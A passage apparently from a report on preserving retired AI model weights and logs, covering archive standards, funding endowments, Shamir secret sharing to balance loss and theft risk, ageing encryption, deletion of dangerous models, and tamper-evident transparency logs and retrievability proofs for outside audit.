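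ISO 16363 gives auditors criteria for judging whether an archive is trustworthy. The 2025 edition has the same text as *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024) by CCSDS, a committee of space agencies. The standard requires at least one off-site copy of everything, along with a copy of the recovery plan. The archive decides how many more copies to keep, and may choose different numbers for different kinds of material. It must be able to show that no single person or event can alter or delete anything outside an approved policy.

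| Standard | Current version | Copies | Location | Succession plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDSA Levels | 2.1 (March 2026) | Two at Level 1, three from Level 2 | Three places with different disaster threats at Level 4 | Not required |
| OAIS (ISO 14721) | Third edition (2025) | No set number | A duplicate in a separate facility | The archive must plan for its own demise |
| ISO 16363 | 2025 | The archive decides | At least one copy off site | Required, with formal procedures |

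ISO 16363 comes closest to addressing common-cause failures, because it requires a plan for failures that could affect several copies. Its explanatory notes mention operator errors repeated on every copy, the same staff managing several copies, major upgrades done everywhere at once, and a tsunami that struck an area where much of the world's storage media was made. But the notes only advise archives to use different hardware, software and procedures, so auditors have to decide how much variety is enough.

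The standard is much firmer about succession. An archive needs a formal plan or an escrow arrangement in case it closes, loses its funding or changes its purpose. It must also watch for signs that it will need to use these arrangements. One suggested method is to compare how long a handover would take with how long the current funding will last. Anthropic's stated intention to look for a way of preserving its weights if the company ceases to exist would not meet the succession requirement. No law obliges an AI company to follow ISO 16363, but a lab could volunteer for an audit.

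### How public archives have failed

In October 2024 attackers took the Internet Archive offline for several days and stole data on about 31 million user accounts. As in the British Library attack, the collections survived but the public lost access to them, and spare copies could not immediately restore access because nobody had a second public service ready to run from them.

The Internet Archive has also faced expensive lawsuits. Four publishers sued it in 2020 for lending scanned books, and an appeals court ruled against it in September 2024. By then it had withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending. Record companies separately demanded hundreds of millions of dollars over its digitised old records, and the parties settled in 2025. A judgment of that size could have bankrupted the organisation and endangered its web pages, which were not in dispute. An archive can limit this risk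 by putting legally contentious material in a separate legal body. A university might likewise want to hold frontier weights in a separate organisation from the rest of its library.

A group of American universities founded the Digital Preservation Network in 2012. It promised to keep deposits for 20 years, with copies at several independently run sites. In 2018 it announced its closure because too few members were paying for it or using it. The sites belonged to other institutions that stayed open, so members could make new arrangements for their files. Although the network had separated its copies well, the organisation that coordinated them was a single point of failure.

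APTrust has a similar dependency, because the University of Virginia Library runs it for all the members. If the library can no longer run it, the consortium's rules call for 14 months' notice and a transition plan. If the governing board can't agree on a plan, depositors should get ten months' warning to remove their files, and APTrust may then delete whatever is left. Ten months is plenty of time to copy 2 TB, but it may be too short to find and vet a new custodian for secret weights.

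LOCKSS became less diverse than its founders had hoped. They kept the protocol simple so that different groups could write their own versions of the software, but the other tasks a LOCKSS box performs proved too complicated. Stanford did nearly all the programming, so every box depends on the same code. Rosenthal warns that almost all digital archives share this problem, since most run Linux on the same type of processor. An attacker who slipped malicious code into a shared update might reach every library at once, even though none of them gives outsiders administrative access.

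An archive network can also have fewer independent copies than members. LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that in a growing number of communities, a few partners run the equipment for everyone else. This saves money, but fifty universities that share four machines have at most four replicas. An AI company comparing custodians should therefore also ask who writes their storage software and who can log in.

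### Paying for copies in advance

Preservation is hard to fund because most of the people it benefits are in the future. Publishers pay 70% of CLOCKSS's income and libraries 30%, and the gap is widening. By analogy, AI companies would probably have to pay for most of an archive of their own models. But custodians that a lab pays year by year all lose that income if the lab goes bankrupt or decides to stop paying. The lab can avoid this by giving each custodian an endowment, a sum invested at the start to cover all later costs.

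The size of the endowment depends on three numbers: c, the first year's cost; k, the share by which the cost falls each year; and r, the interest rate after inflation. The custodian pays c immediately, c(1 − k) after one year, c(1 − k)² after two, and so on. Money set aside now grows by a factor of 1 + r each year, so covering the second payment takes only c(1 − k)/(1 + r) today. Each later payment needs (1 − k)/(1 + r) times as much as the one before, and adding them all up gives

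fund = c(1 + r)/(r + k)

The table uses a first-year cost of $1,000 and an interest rate of 2%.

| Yearly change in cost | Fund needed forever | Fund needed for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 35% | $2,760 | $2,760 |
| Falls by 10% | $8,500 | $8,300 |
| No change | $51,000 | $22,800 |
| Rises by 1% | $102,000 | $26,100 |

Disk prices fell by roughly 30% to 40% a year for decades, but the decline slowed sharply after about 2010. An archive that had counted on the old rate would have set aside far too little. If costs rise as fast as the interest rate, no fund is large enough to last forever. A commitment to store data for 30 years is much easier to budget for, because even the most expensive case in the table requires a fund only about three times as large as the one needed if costs fall by a steady 10%.

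A 2026 estimate puts the cost of storing a multi-terabyte inference bundle at a few hundred dollars a year on ordinary cloud services, or about $10,000 over thirty years with some redundancy. If the $10,000 is spread evenly, at $333 a year, a fund of about $7,600 earning 2% interest would cover all 30 payments at constant prices. At the same interest rate, a fund of $10,000 would pay for storage indefinitely if costs fell by at least 1.4% a year.

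The estimate is plausible for renting storage, but it leaves out the cost of most of what makes copies independent. Downloading the 2 TB file for a fixity check costs about $180 at the rate cloud companies commonly charge, around $0.09 per gigabyte. Four checks a year cost $720, more than twice the yearly storage bill. Running the checks on the provider's own machines is cheaper, but then the custodian has to trust those machines.

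Staff time probably costs far more than storage. Staff have to review the checks, look after the encryption keys, replace equipment, vet colleagues, practise recovery and renew contracts. If this takes ten working days a year at $600 a day, labour costs $6,000 a year, 18 times as much as storage. Wages don't fall as disk prices do, so the "no change" row is the better guide. On that basis, 30 years of labour would need a fund of about $137,000, or $411,000 for three custodians. These inputs are guesses, and strong protection against theft could cost many times more. Such a sum would be easy for a frontier lab to pay but probably too much for a university library.

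Logs need a separate budget. If $333 a year pays for 2 TB, the 19 TB of transcripts would cost about $3,170 a year. Keeping them forever would take an endowment of about $27,000 if costs fell by 10% a year, or $161,500 if they didn't fall at all. A lab that produced another 19 TB every year would need another endowment each year.

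## Can several institutions hold secret weights without making theft easier?

Each additional full copy of a model's weights makes the model harder to lose but easier to steal, because the model survives as long as one custodian keeps its copy, and a thief needs to steal from only one custodian.

Suppose each of n custodians has a chance p of losing its copy and a chance q of being robbed. If the custodians are independent, then

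chance of loss = pⁿ

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table assumes that p and q are each 10% over the whole life of the archive. Nobody has measured either figure for AI weights.

| Full copies | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Each extra copy cuts the remaining risk of loss by nine tenths, so the absolute reduction soon becomes very small, but each copy also adds seven to nine percentage points to the risk of theft. Libraries that preserve published journals can ignore the risk of theft.

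A method called secret sharing avoids most of this conflict. It turns the file into, say, five shares, so that any three restore the file and any two reveal nothing about it.

### Advice on limiting copies

The best-known advice on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

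At RAND's level 2, a company keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them with 256-bit keys and gathers all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. At level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make another copy. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by state hackers. It allows a copy at each of several protected sites but never allows third parties access to the weights. RAND recommends limiting copies because a thief can take the least secure one, however well the company guards the others.

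RAND's Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. At this level, the company must not have any way to recover a lost encryption key, so losing the key means losing the data forever. An archivist would want lost keys to be recoverable, but RAND was writing about theft and left the availability of the weights outside its scope.

RAND's limits on outgoing data would also affect how a company delivers a replica. At level 4, a protected site might be allowed to send out no more than 5% of the size of the weights over its network connections each year. For the 2 TB example file, that is 100 GB a year, so copying the whole file over the network would take 20 years for a thief or a legitimate archivist. The archivist would have to use physical drives instead.

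In July 2026, RAND extended this framework to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge behind a model, which are harder to protect because they are spread among many people. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can now use proven technology to build facilities for running models at that level, though only with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access.

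*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent detailed advice on storing weights. It is a draft from a task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs. It would confine each "weight enclave", an isolated network with direct access to the weights, to a single facility. A company could still keep replicas in enclaves in several cities, but it could not connect the enclaves directly by network, and large transfers between them would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

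The draft also requires two people to approve critical operations involving the models it covers, though each company decides which operations are critical. One suggested way to enforce this is to cryptographically split the necessary knowledge between the two people. Secret sharing between institutions applies the same idea on a larger scale.

RAND and the task force were advising companies on their own security, so applying their advice to outside custodians is an extrapolation. RAND's ban on third-party access would clearly rule out giving a university a full copy. But holding a single share is arguably not access to the weights, because one share reveals nothing.

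### Full copies, encrypted copies and shares

Full copies are the simplest design. Any custodian can restore the model alone, and anyone who robs or bribes one custodian gets everything.

If the copies are encrypted, the risks of loss and theft depend on who holds the key. If all five custodians hold it, a thief who breaks into one of them can take both the file and the key, so encryption adds little protection. If only the company holds it, a thief who robs a custodian gets unreadable data. But if the company then loses the key, for example in a chaotic bankruptcy, all five copies become useless. If the key has a 10% chance of being lost and a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing the model goes back up to 10%. The chance of theft falls to 4.1%, because the thief needs both the key (10%) and at least one copy (41%).

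The company can avoid this single point of failure by using secret sharing to split either the key or the file itself among the custodians. Splitting the key takes much less storage because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. Splitting the file keeps it secret without relying on any cipher.

### How Shamir's scheme works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. In this method, the secret can be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis. Any three points on the curve determine the parabola and therefore the secret, but two points do not.

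Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The company picks two random numbers, here 10 and 2, and uses them to make the formula

f(x) = 7 + 10x + 2x²

It then calculates f for each custodian's number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. Any other prime larger than the secret would also work.

| Custodian | f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
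|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 10 + 2 = 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 + 20 + 8 = 35 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 + 30 + 18 = 55 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 + 40 + 32 = 79 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 + 50 + 50 = 107 | 5 |

The company gives each custodian one share and erases the two random numbers. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret, which is f(0), with a standard formula for three points on a parabola:

3 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 4 = 7

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 calculate 10 × 4 − 15 × 11 + 6 × 5 = −95, and adding 17 six times gives 7 again.

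A thief who steals the shares of custodians 1 and 2 knows that the secret is 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 plus the third share, or 3 plus an unknown number. The third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be any of them too. The thief can't use the two stolen shares to narrow down the secret, even with a faster computer.

For a real file, a program does this separately for each byte, using a form of arithmetic suited to the 256 values a byte can have. Each share is as long as the original, so the 2 TB example file becomes five shares of 2 TB. The company also needs two new random bytes for every byte of the file, 4 TB in all, which should come from physical noise. If a program generates them from a short starting number instead, the file stays secret only as long as nobody cracks that program.

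### The odds with five custodians

With a 3-of-5 split, the model is lost if three or more custodians lose their shares. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that exactly three, exactly four or all five do is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9%. A thief also has to rob at least three custodians, so with the same 10% assumption the chance of theft is 0.9% as well. The split is better than one full copy on both counts, and slightly better than two full copies, which have a 1% chance of loss and a 19% chance of theft.

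The company can favour one goal over the other by changing the number of shares needed.

| Split | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For a model with dangerous abilities, a 4-of-5 split might be better, since theft could do harm within days and nobody can undo it. Adding custodians while raising the threshold, as in the 4-of-7 split, reduces both risks, but the company must then find and vet seven organisations.

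These figures apply to the archive alone, and a company will usually want to keep its own full copy. If that copy also has a 10% chance of loss and a 10% chance of theft, adding a 3-of-5 archive elsewhere lowers the overall chance of loss from 10% to 0.09% and raises the chance of theft only from 10% to 10.8%. Giving one outside custodian a full copy instead would lower the chance of loss to 1% but raise the chance of theft to 19%. So several institutions can hold the weights without making theft much easier, as long as no single one holds enough to restore the model.

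The calculation assumes that the robberies are independent. RAND expects the most capable states to know of many software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and one such flaw could open every custodian that uses the same program. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that reaches all five custodians, the chance of theft from the 3-of-5 archive doubles to about 1.8%. Using different software at each custodian therefore protects against theft as well as loss. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to network links between facilities, where traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

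Secret sharing also makes the weights harder to use and check. Nobody can run or examine the model until someone gathers three shares and rebuilds it, which puts a full copy in one place. Secret sharing therefore suits a dark archive but not a model that researchers use every week. Because the shares all differ, custodians can't compare them in polls as LOCKSS libraries do. Each custodian has to check its share against that share's checksum, and outsiders need some other proof that the custodian still has it.

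### Storage for 2 TB

Another design needs less storage. It combines encryption with an erasure code, which adds spare pieces to a file. The company encrypts the file, cuts the result into three pieces and calculates two more, so that any three of the five restore the whole. Each piece takes up 0.67 TB. The company then splits the key among the same five custodians, so that any three of them can rebuild it.

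The last column of the table gives the chance that a thief obtains the full weights if someone eventually breaks the cipher. It uses the same 10% risks as before.

| Design | Total storage | Loss | Theft while the cipher holds | Theft if the cipher fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 2 TB | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five full copies | 10 TB | 0.001% | 41% | 41% |
| Five encrypted copies, only the company has the key | 10 TB | 10% | 4.1% | 41% |
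| Five encrypted copies, key split 3-of-5 | 10 TB | 0.9% | 0.9% | 41% |
| Five encrypted pieces, key split 3-of-5 | 3.3 TB | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| File split 3-of-5 with Shamir's scheme | 10 TB | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The encrypted pieces are less secure than they appear in the table. If the cipher fails, a thief with one piece may be able to read up to a third of the weights, whereas a single Shamir share never reveals anything about them.

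At the earlier estimate of $333 a year for 2 TB, the encrypted pieces would cost about $555 a year and the Shamir shares $1,665. The difference would be negligible for a frontier lab. For the 19 TB of transcripts, Shamir's scheme would need 95 TB and cost about $15,800 a year, three times as much as encrypted pieces. Each new batch of logs would add to that cost.

### Why encryption ages

In 2007 a project called POTSHARDS designed an archive to keep data secret for decades by dividing it among several organisations. *Data protection by means of fragmentation in various different distributed storage systems* (2017) gives two reasons why the project's designers chose splitting over encryption. The first is that managing keys over many years is expensive, and nobody can guarantee that a key won't be lost. The second is that new technology may make even the strongest cipher easy to break.

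A thief can copy an encrypted file today and wait until its cipher can be broken. The custodians can re-encrypt their own copies with a better cipher, but this doesn't protect the copy the thief already has. *ELSA* (2018), which describes a system for storing large datasets, concludes that anything that must remain confidential for a long time needs strong protection from the start.

Some types of encryption age faster than others. Public-key methods let two parties who have never met agree on a key over the internet. Their security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large number.

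On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, a note on the larger prime factor, dates the previous record to February 2020. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible symmetric key, so a 128-bit key takes about 18 quadrillion times as much work as a 74-bit one. Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits, so the new record doesn't break them.

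A more serious warning came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before anyone found them. The companies didn't name the algorithms and won't publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

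The US government was less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while the same day it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Until someone names the affected algorithms, an archive can't tell which of its older key exchanges are unsafe.

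The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These public-key methods, designed to resist quantum computers, are a sensible choice for an archive now, but they are new. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a further standard. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. It cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Another candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

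Symmetric ciphers have held up better. AES, the most widely used, scrambles data in repeated rounds. In the same project, Claude made the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128, which uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds, between 200 and 800 times faster. The full cipher remains unbroken. Even the attack on the weakened version works only if the victim encrypts 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and an archive that encrypts one file and then goes offline would never do that. Anyone can check an attack that takes a few hours by running the code, but the AES attack needs too much data to run. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a machine-checked proof can help, but human experts must still confirm that it proves the right statement. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack works.

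Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI is getting good at breaking ciphers at the best possible time, because the world is already replacing its public-key methods. He thinks this holds unless we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where symmetric ciphers can be secure but public-key methods can't. There, custodians could still encrypt a file with AES, but they would have to hand over the key in person.

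An archive encrypted with AES can still be vulnerable through its public-key methods. Companies often encrypt a file with a symmetric key, then encrypt that key with RSA or a similar method and store it next to the file. Anyone who breaks the public-key method can recover the symmetric key and decrypt the file without breaking AES. For a file that should stay secret until 2056, splitting the symmetric key among the custodians and delivering the parts by hand would be safer.

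### Keeping the shares secret for decades

The secrecy of Shamir's scheme doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so no discovery about RSA or AES can weaken the shares. But if the company sends the shares over the internet with ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper can record three of the transfers, wait until the encryption fails and rebuild the model. *ELSA* suggests protecting such transfers with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. For a 2 TB share, a courier would first have to carry a 2 TB key to the custodian, which is no easier than carrying the share.

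Over decades, a patient thief might also rob one custodian in 2030, another in 2040 and a third in 2050. *Towards a New Paradigm for Privacy and Security in Cloud Services* (2015) describes the usual remedy, proactive secret sharing, in which the custodians renew their shares from time to time. In the earlier example, they could add a second formula that is zero at x = 0, such as x + x². The five shares change from 2, 1, 4, 11 and 5 to 4, 7, 16, 14 and 1. The first three new shares still give the secret:

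3 × 4 − 3 × 7 + 16 = 7

But a thief who combines the first two old shares with the third new one gets 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 16 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2. Old shares are useless to the thief unless three of them date from the same period, so the custodians have to erase their old shares after each renewal.

A 10% chance of robbery over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. If the custodians renew their shares every year, a thief has to rob three of them in the same year, and the 30-year chance of theft falls from 0.9% to about 0.001%. The chance of loss falls just as far if they also notice and replace lost shares within a year.

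Renewing shares of a large file requires moving a lot of data. So that no single custodian controls the renewal, each one chooses its own random formula and sends the resulting adjustments to the other four. For the example file, this takes 20 deliveries of 2 TB each, or 40 TB in total. If the deliveries must go by courier, renewing every five or ten years is more realistic. Renewing a split 32-byte key requires sending only 640 bytes, but it doesn't protect the file if the cipher fails.

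Replacing a lost share can also expose the model, because the simplest way to calculate it is to bring three surviving shares together, which puts enough data to rebuild the model in one place. According to *Data Protection* (2015), POTSHARDS avoided this by having the surviving archives combine their data with random blocks and send the mixture to a replacement archive in several rounds. The replacement received the random blocks only at the end and used them to recover the lost data.

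Some of this effort may be unnecessary for ordinary weights. Most of what a 2026 model can do will probably be commonplace by 2050, and its trade secrets will be out of date, so a thief who breaks the cipher then will gain little. That reasoning fails for a model that could help design biological weapons, and for logs of private conversations. *PROPYLA* (2017), another storage design based on secret sharing, was meant for health records, tax data and legal documents, which can remain sensitive for just as long. It also hides which records a user looks at. For a typical retired model, encrypted pieces with a split key are probably good enough, and a company could reserve Shamir's scheme for its most dangerous models and most private logs.

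### Destroying a model that turns out to be dangerous

Haggstrom objects to unconditional preservation because a company may need to delete a dangerous model. This objection seems stronger when outsiders hold copies. The essay imagines data centres with sprinkler systems full of gasoline for such an emergency, but the company could destroy only the copies in its own buildings.

The objection is strong against full copies. All five custodians would have to destroy theirs, and the model would survive if even one refused or overlooked a backup tape. If each custodian independently has a 90% chance of fully carrying out the order, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

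Destroying a k-of-n archive requires destroying n − k + 1 shares. For a 3-of-5 split, that means any three, because the remaining two reveal nothing. The chance that at least three of the five custodians comply is 99.1%. Governments still have no reliable way to verify that somebody has deleted a file, but this split lets them tolerate two custodians who lie about it.

This works only if no thief or custodian has kept extra shares. Suppose someone stole one share years ago and three other custodians now destroy theirs. If the stolen share came from one of those three, it and the two remaining shares can restore the model. All five custodians should therefore destroy their shares if they can, and regularly renewing the shares reduces the risk from old stolen ones. Each custodian also has to destroy every backup of its share.

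Custodians can make encrypted weights unreadable more quickly than weights split into Shamir shares, because they only have to destroy enough parts of the key. But the encrypted files may survive, and anyone who keeps a copy could recover the weights if the cipher is later broken. Destroying three Shamir shares, by contrast, makes the weights permanently unrecoverable.

The same property makes the archive easier to destroy by mistake. Any three custodians can destroy the model by deleting their shares, whether they act on a good reason, a forged message or pressure from a government. With five full copies, a single custodian who refused could have saved it. The company shouldn't be able to trigger the deletion alone, since an intruder or a new chief executive could then do the same. Each custodian could check the order independently and wait a few days before acting. That delay would do little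 harm, because offline shares can't run. The emergency Haggstrom describes concerns the model's running copies, which the company can shut down within minutes while the custodians deliberate.

The company's own files are a bigger obstacle to deletion, because destroying the shares doesn't remove the copies and snapshots left over from training and use. A company that wants to be able to delete a model needs to track those copies from the beginning, as RAND recommends for protection against theft.

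A fixed deletion date, which one of Haggstrom's readers suggested for dangerous models, would also be easier to enforce with shares. Only three custodians in a 3-of-5 split would have to delete their shares on time, whereas all five would have to act if each held a full copy.

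## How can outsiders check that the records are complete and unaltered?

If an AI company publishes a fingerprint of a log on the day it writes the log, outsiders can confirm decades later that nobody has changed it. But a fingerprint can't show that the log was complete or truthful to begin with. For that, somebody independent has to be there when the company makes the record.

An outsider can't rely on the company's own fixity checks, because the company usually holds the checksums as well as the files and could replace both.

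### Logs that reveal tampering

SHA-256, a secure checksum algorithm, turns any file into a 32-byte string called a hash. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same hash.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Updating entry 501 to match breaks its link to entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. An outsider who has saved only the latest hash can detect a change anywhere in the log. But checking one old entry requires a hash for every later one, which could total 32 GB in a log with a billion entries.

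A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The company hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and three hashes:

1. The checker hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the hash of entry 3.
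2. The checker combines that result with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
3. The checker combines that result with the joint hash of entries 5 to 7, and compares the outcome with the published root.

Each step doubles the number of entries covered. Thirty steps cover 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so proving one entry among a billion takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The checker learns nothing about the other entries except their hashes. The company should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

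The company can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose an outsider saved the root when the log had four entries. Once the log has seven, the company supplies the joint hash of entries 5 to 7. The outsider combines this with the old root, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

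The company regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the company's digital signature. The result is a transparency log, an append-only public list of fingerprints. Outsiders can detect later changes to the list even if the entries themselves stay secret.

A dishonest company could still keep two versions of the log and show one to a regulator and the other to everyone else. Each version would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues warn that this would defeat their auditing methods, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Outsiders can detect this by comparing what they were shown, as an earlier draft of the standard, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, explains. If two people hold signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots, the company's signatures prove that it cheated.

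Outside witnesses can make these comparisons routine. Suppose five organisations receive every new tree head, check that it extends the last one they saw, and add their own signatures. If outsiders accept only heads with four witness signatures, two conflicting heads would need eight signatures in total. At least three of the five witnesses would have to sign both, so the company would have to corrupt that many. Requiring only three signatures would keep the log running when two witnesses are offline, but a single corrupt witness might be enough to deceive people.

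Witnessing requires very little storage. A tree head with its signatures takes up perhaps 200 bytes, so 30 years of hourly heads come to about 53 megabytes, although switching to post-quantum signatures would increase that. Witnesses never see the contents of the logs, so a company can add more witnesses without making theft easier. If the company loses its logs, the witnesses can prove that something is missing but can't restore it.

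### A failure that public logs exposed

The web has used such logs for more than ten years in a system called Certificate Transparency. A secure website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate issued by a company called a certification authority. Any authority can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one careless authority can help an impostor pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested.

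In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in these logs that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec said its staff had created the certificate during internal testing, and counted 23 such certificates. Within minutes, Google found more in the logs. Symantec searched again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 existing sites and 2,458 for site names that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates. After further problems, Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018.

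Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. But Certificate Transparency has two advantages that an AI company's log would lack. Website owners know which certificates they requested, so they can recognise a bad one. Browsers can also refuse unlogged certificates, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log the ones they issue.

Nobody outside an AI company knows everything its internal logs should contain, but outside testers know which tests they ran. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could ask a developer to prove that all 43 runs of its cybersecurity test were in the log. A regulator could disregard any safety claim whose evaluation record the company had not logged before release. If the company also had to log each test run before starting it, it could not repeat a test until the result looked good and then report only that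 run.

### Renewing time stamps before they expire

A signed tree head also proves when a record existed, but only while its signature is hard to forge. Someone who can forge the signature in 2045 can produce a false tree head dated 2026. The usual protection is to keep renewing the evidence, as *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) describes. This standard, also known as RFC 4998, was written for archives that may have to keep signed data for 30 years or more.

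An independent authority first time-stamps the archive by signing its root hash together with the date. Before the authority's signature method becomes weak, the archive gets a new time stamp that covers the old one. Suppose the original stamp dates from 2026 and the archive gets new ones in 2036 and 2046. In 2050, a checker starts with the 2046 stamp, which is still secure. That stamp proves that the 2036 stamp existed by 2046, when nobody could yet forge a 2036 stamp. The 2036 stamp proves the same about the original.

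This kind of renewal takes only a few kilobytes and doesn't require accessing the archived files. If the hash function is becoming weak, the archive has to read every file again, hash it with a stronger function and get a new stamp for the result. Rereading the 19 TB of transcripts takes about 26 hours on a single drive. Keyfactor lists both kinds of renewal as features of Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, so archives don't have to write the software themselves.

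Weak hash functions are a bigger risk when the company itself is suspected of cheating. In 2017 researchers created two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. An outsider would have to forge a match for an existing file, which is much harder. But a company could prepare two versions of a safety report in advance, register their shared hash, and choose decades later which version to produce.

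Gondrom and colleagues advise archives to keep at least two sets of evidence, with different hash functions, authorities and signature methods, because an algorithm may be weak before the public learns of the weakness. The unnamed flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 show that this can happen. Many authorities use the same signature method, so the discovery of one flaw could undermine all their stamps at once. Printing hashes is a useful supplement. In 1995 the company Surety began publishing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, and a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library that kept it.

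A time stamp on an encrypted file covers its exact bits, so if the archive re-encrypts the file with a stronger cipher, the old time stamp no longer matches. Gondrom and colleagues also warn that somebody might find another key or decryption method that turns the same bits into different contents. A lab can reduce both problems by also time-stamping a hash of the unencrypted weights.

If a model's weights are divided by secret sharing, re-hashing the original weights would require bringing enough shares together to rebuild the model. The lab should therefore also register a hash of each share, so that each custodian can re-hash its own share without anyone reassembling the model.

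### Proving that a lab still has the weights

A published hash doesn't prove that a lab still has the model, because the lab could delete a retired model and repeat its hash whenever anyone asked. LOCKSS libraries prevent this by sending each other new random numbers to include in the hash calculation. But each library checks the answer against its own copy of the file, and outsiders have no copy of secret weights.

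In 2007 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced proofs of retrievability, which let a holder show that it still has a file without sending it. In a method Hovav Shacham and Brent Waters published in 2008, an auditor prepares a tag for every block of the file. To do this, the auditor needs temporary access to the file but doesn't have to keep a copy.

In a small example, the file has three blocks with the values 5, 9 and 2. The auditor chooses a secret multiplier, 3, and a secret number for each block. To compute a block's tag, the auditor adds its secret number to 3 times its value and, as in Shamir's scheme, keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17.

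| Block | Value | Secret number | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 + 15 = 19, remainder 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 11 + 27 = 38, remainder 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12, remainder 12 |

The lab stores the blocks and the tags, and the auditor keeps the secret numbers. Later the auditor asks for twice block 1 plus five times block 3, and for the same combination of their tags. The lab calculates

blocks: 2 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 20, remainder 3

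tags: 2 × 2 + 5 × 12 = 64, remainder 13

and returns the numbers 3 and 13. The auditor checks them with the secret numbers:

2 × 4 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 47, remainder 13

If the lab had lost block 3 and guessed that it was 4, its first answer would have been 13. The auditor would then have expected a tag total of 9, not the lab's 13. Real systems use very large primes instead of 17, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. The proof stays short no matter how many blocks the auditor asks about.

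Some versions let anyone check a proof without knowing a secret. These usually rely on public-key cryptography, so a lab may have to replace them as the cryptography ages. In the basic method, each answer is a sum of the blocks, so it reveals a little about them. For secret weights, the lab should use a version that masks the sum with random numbers.

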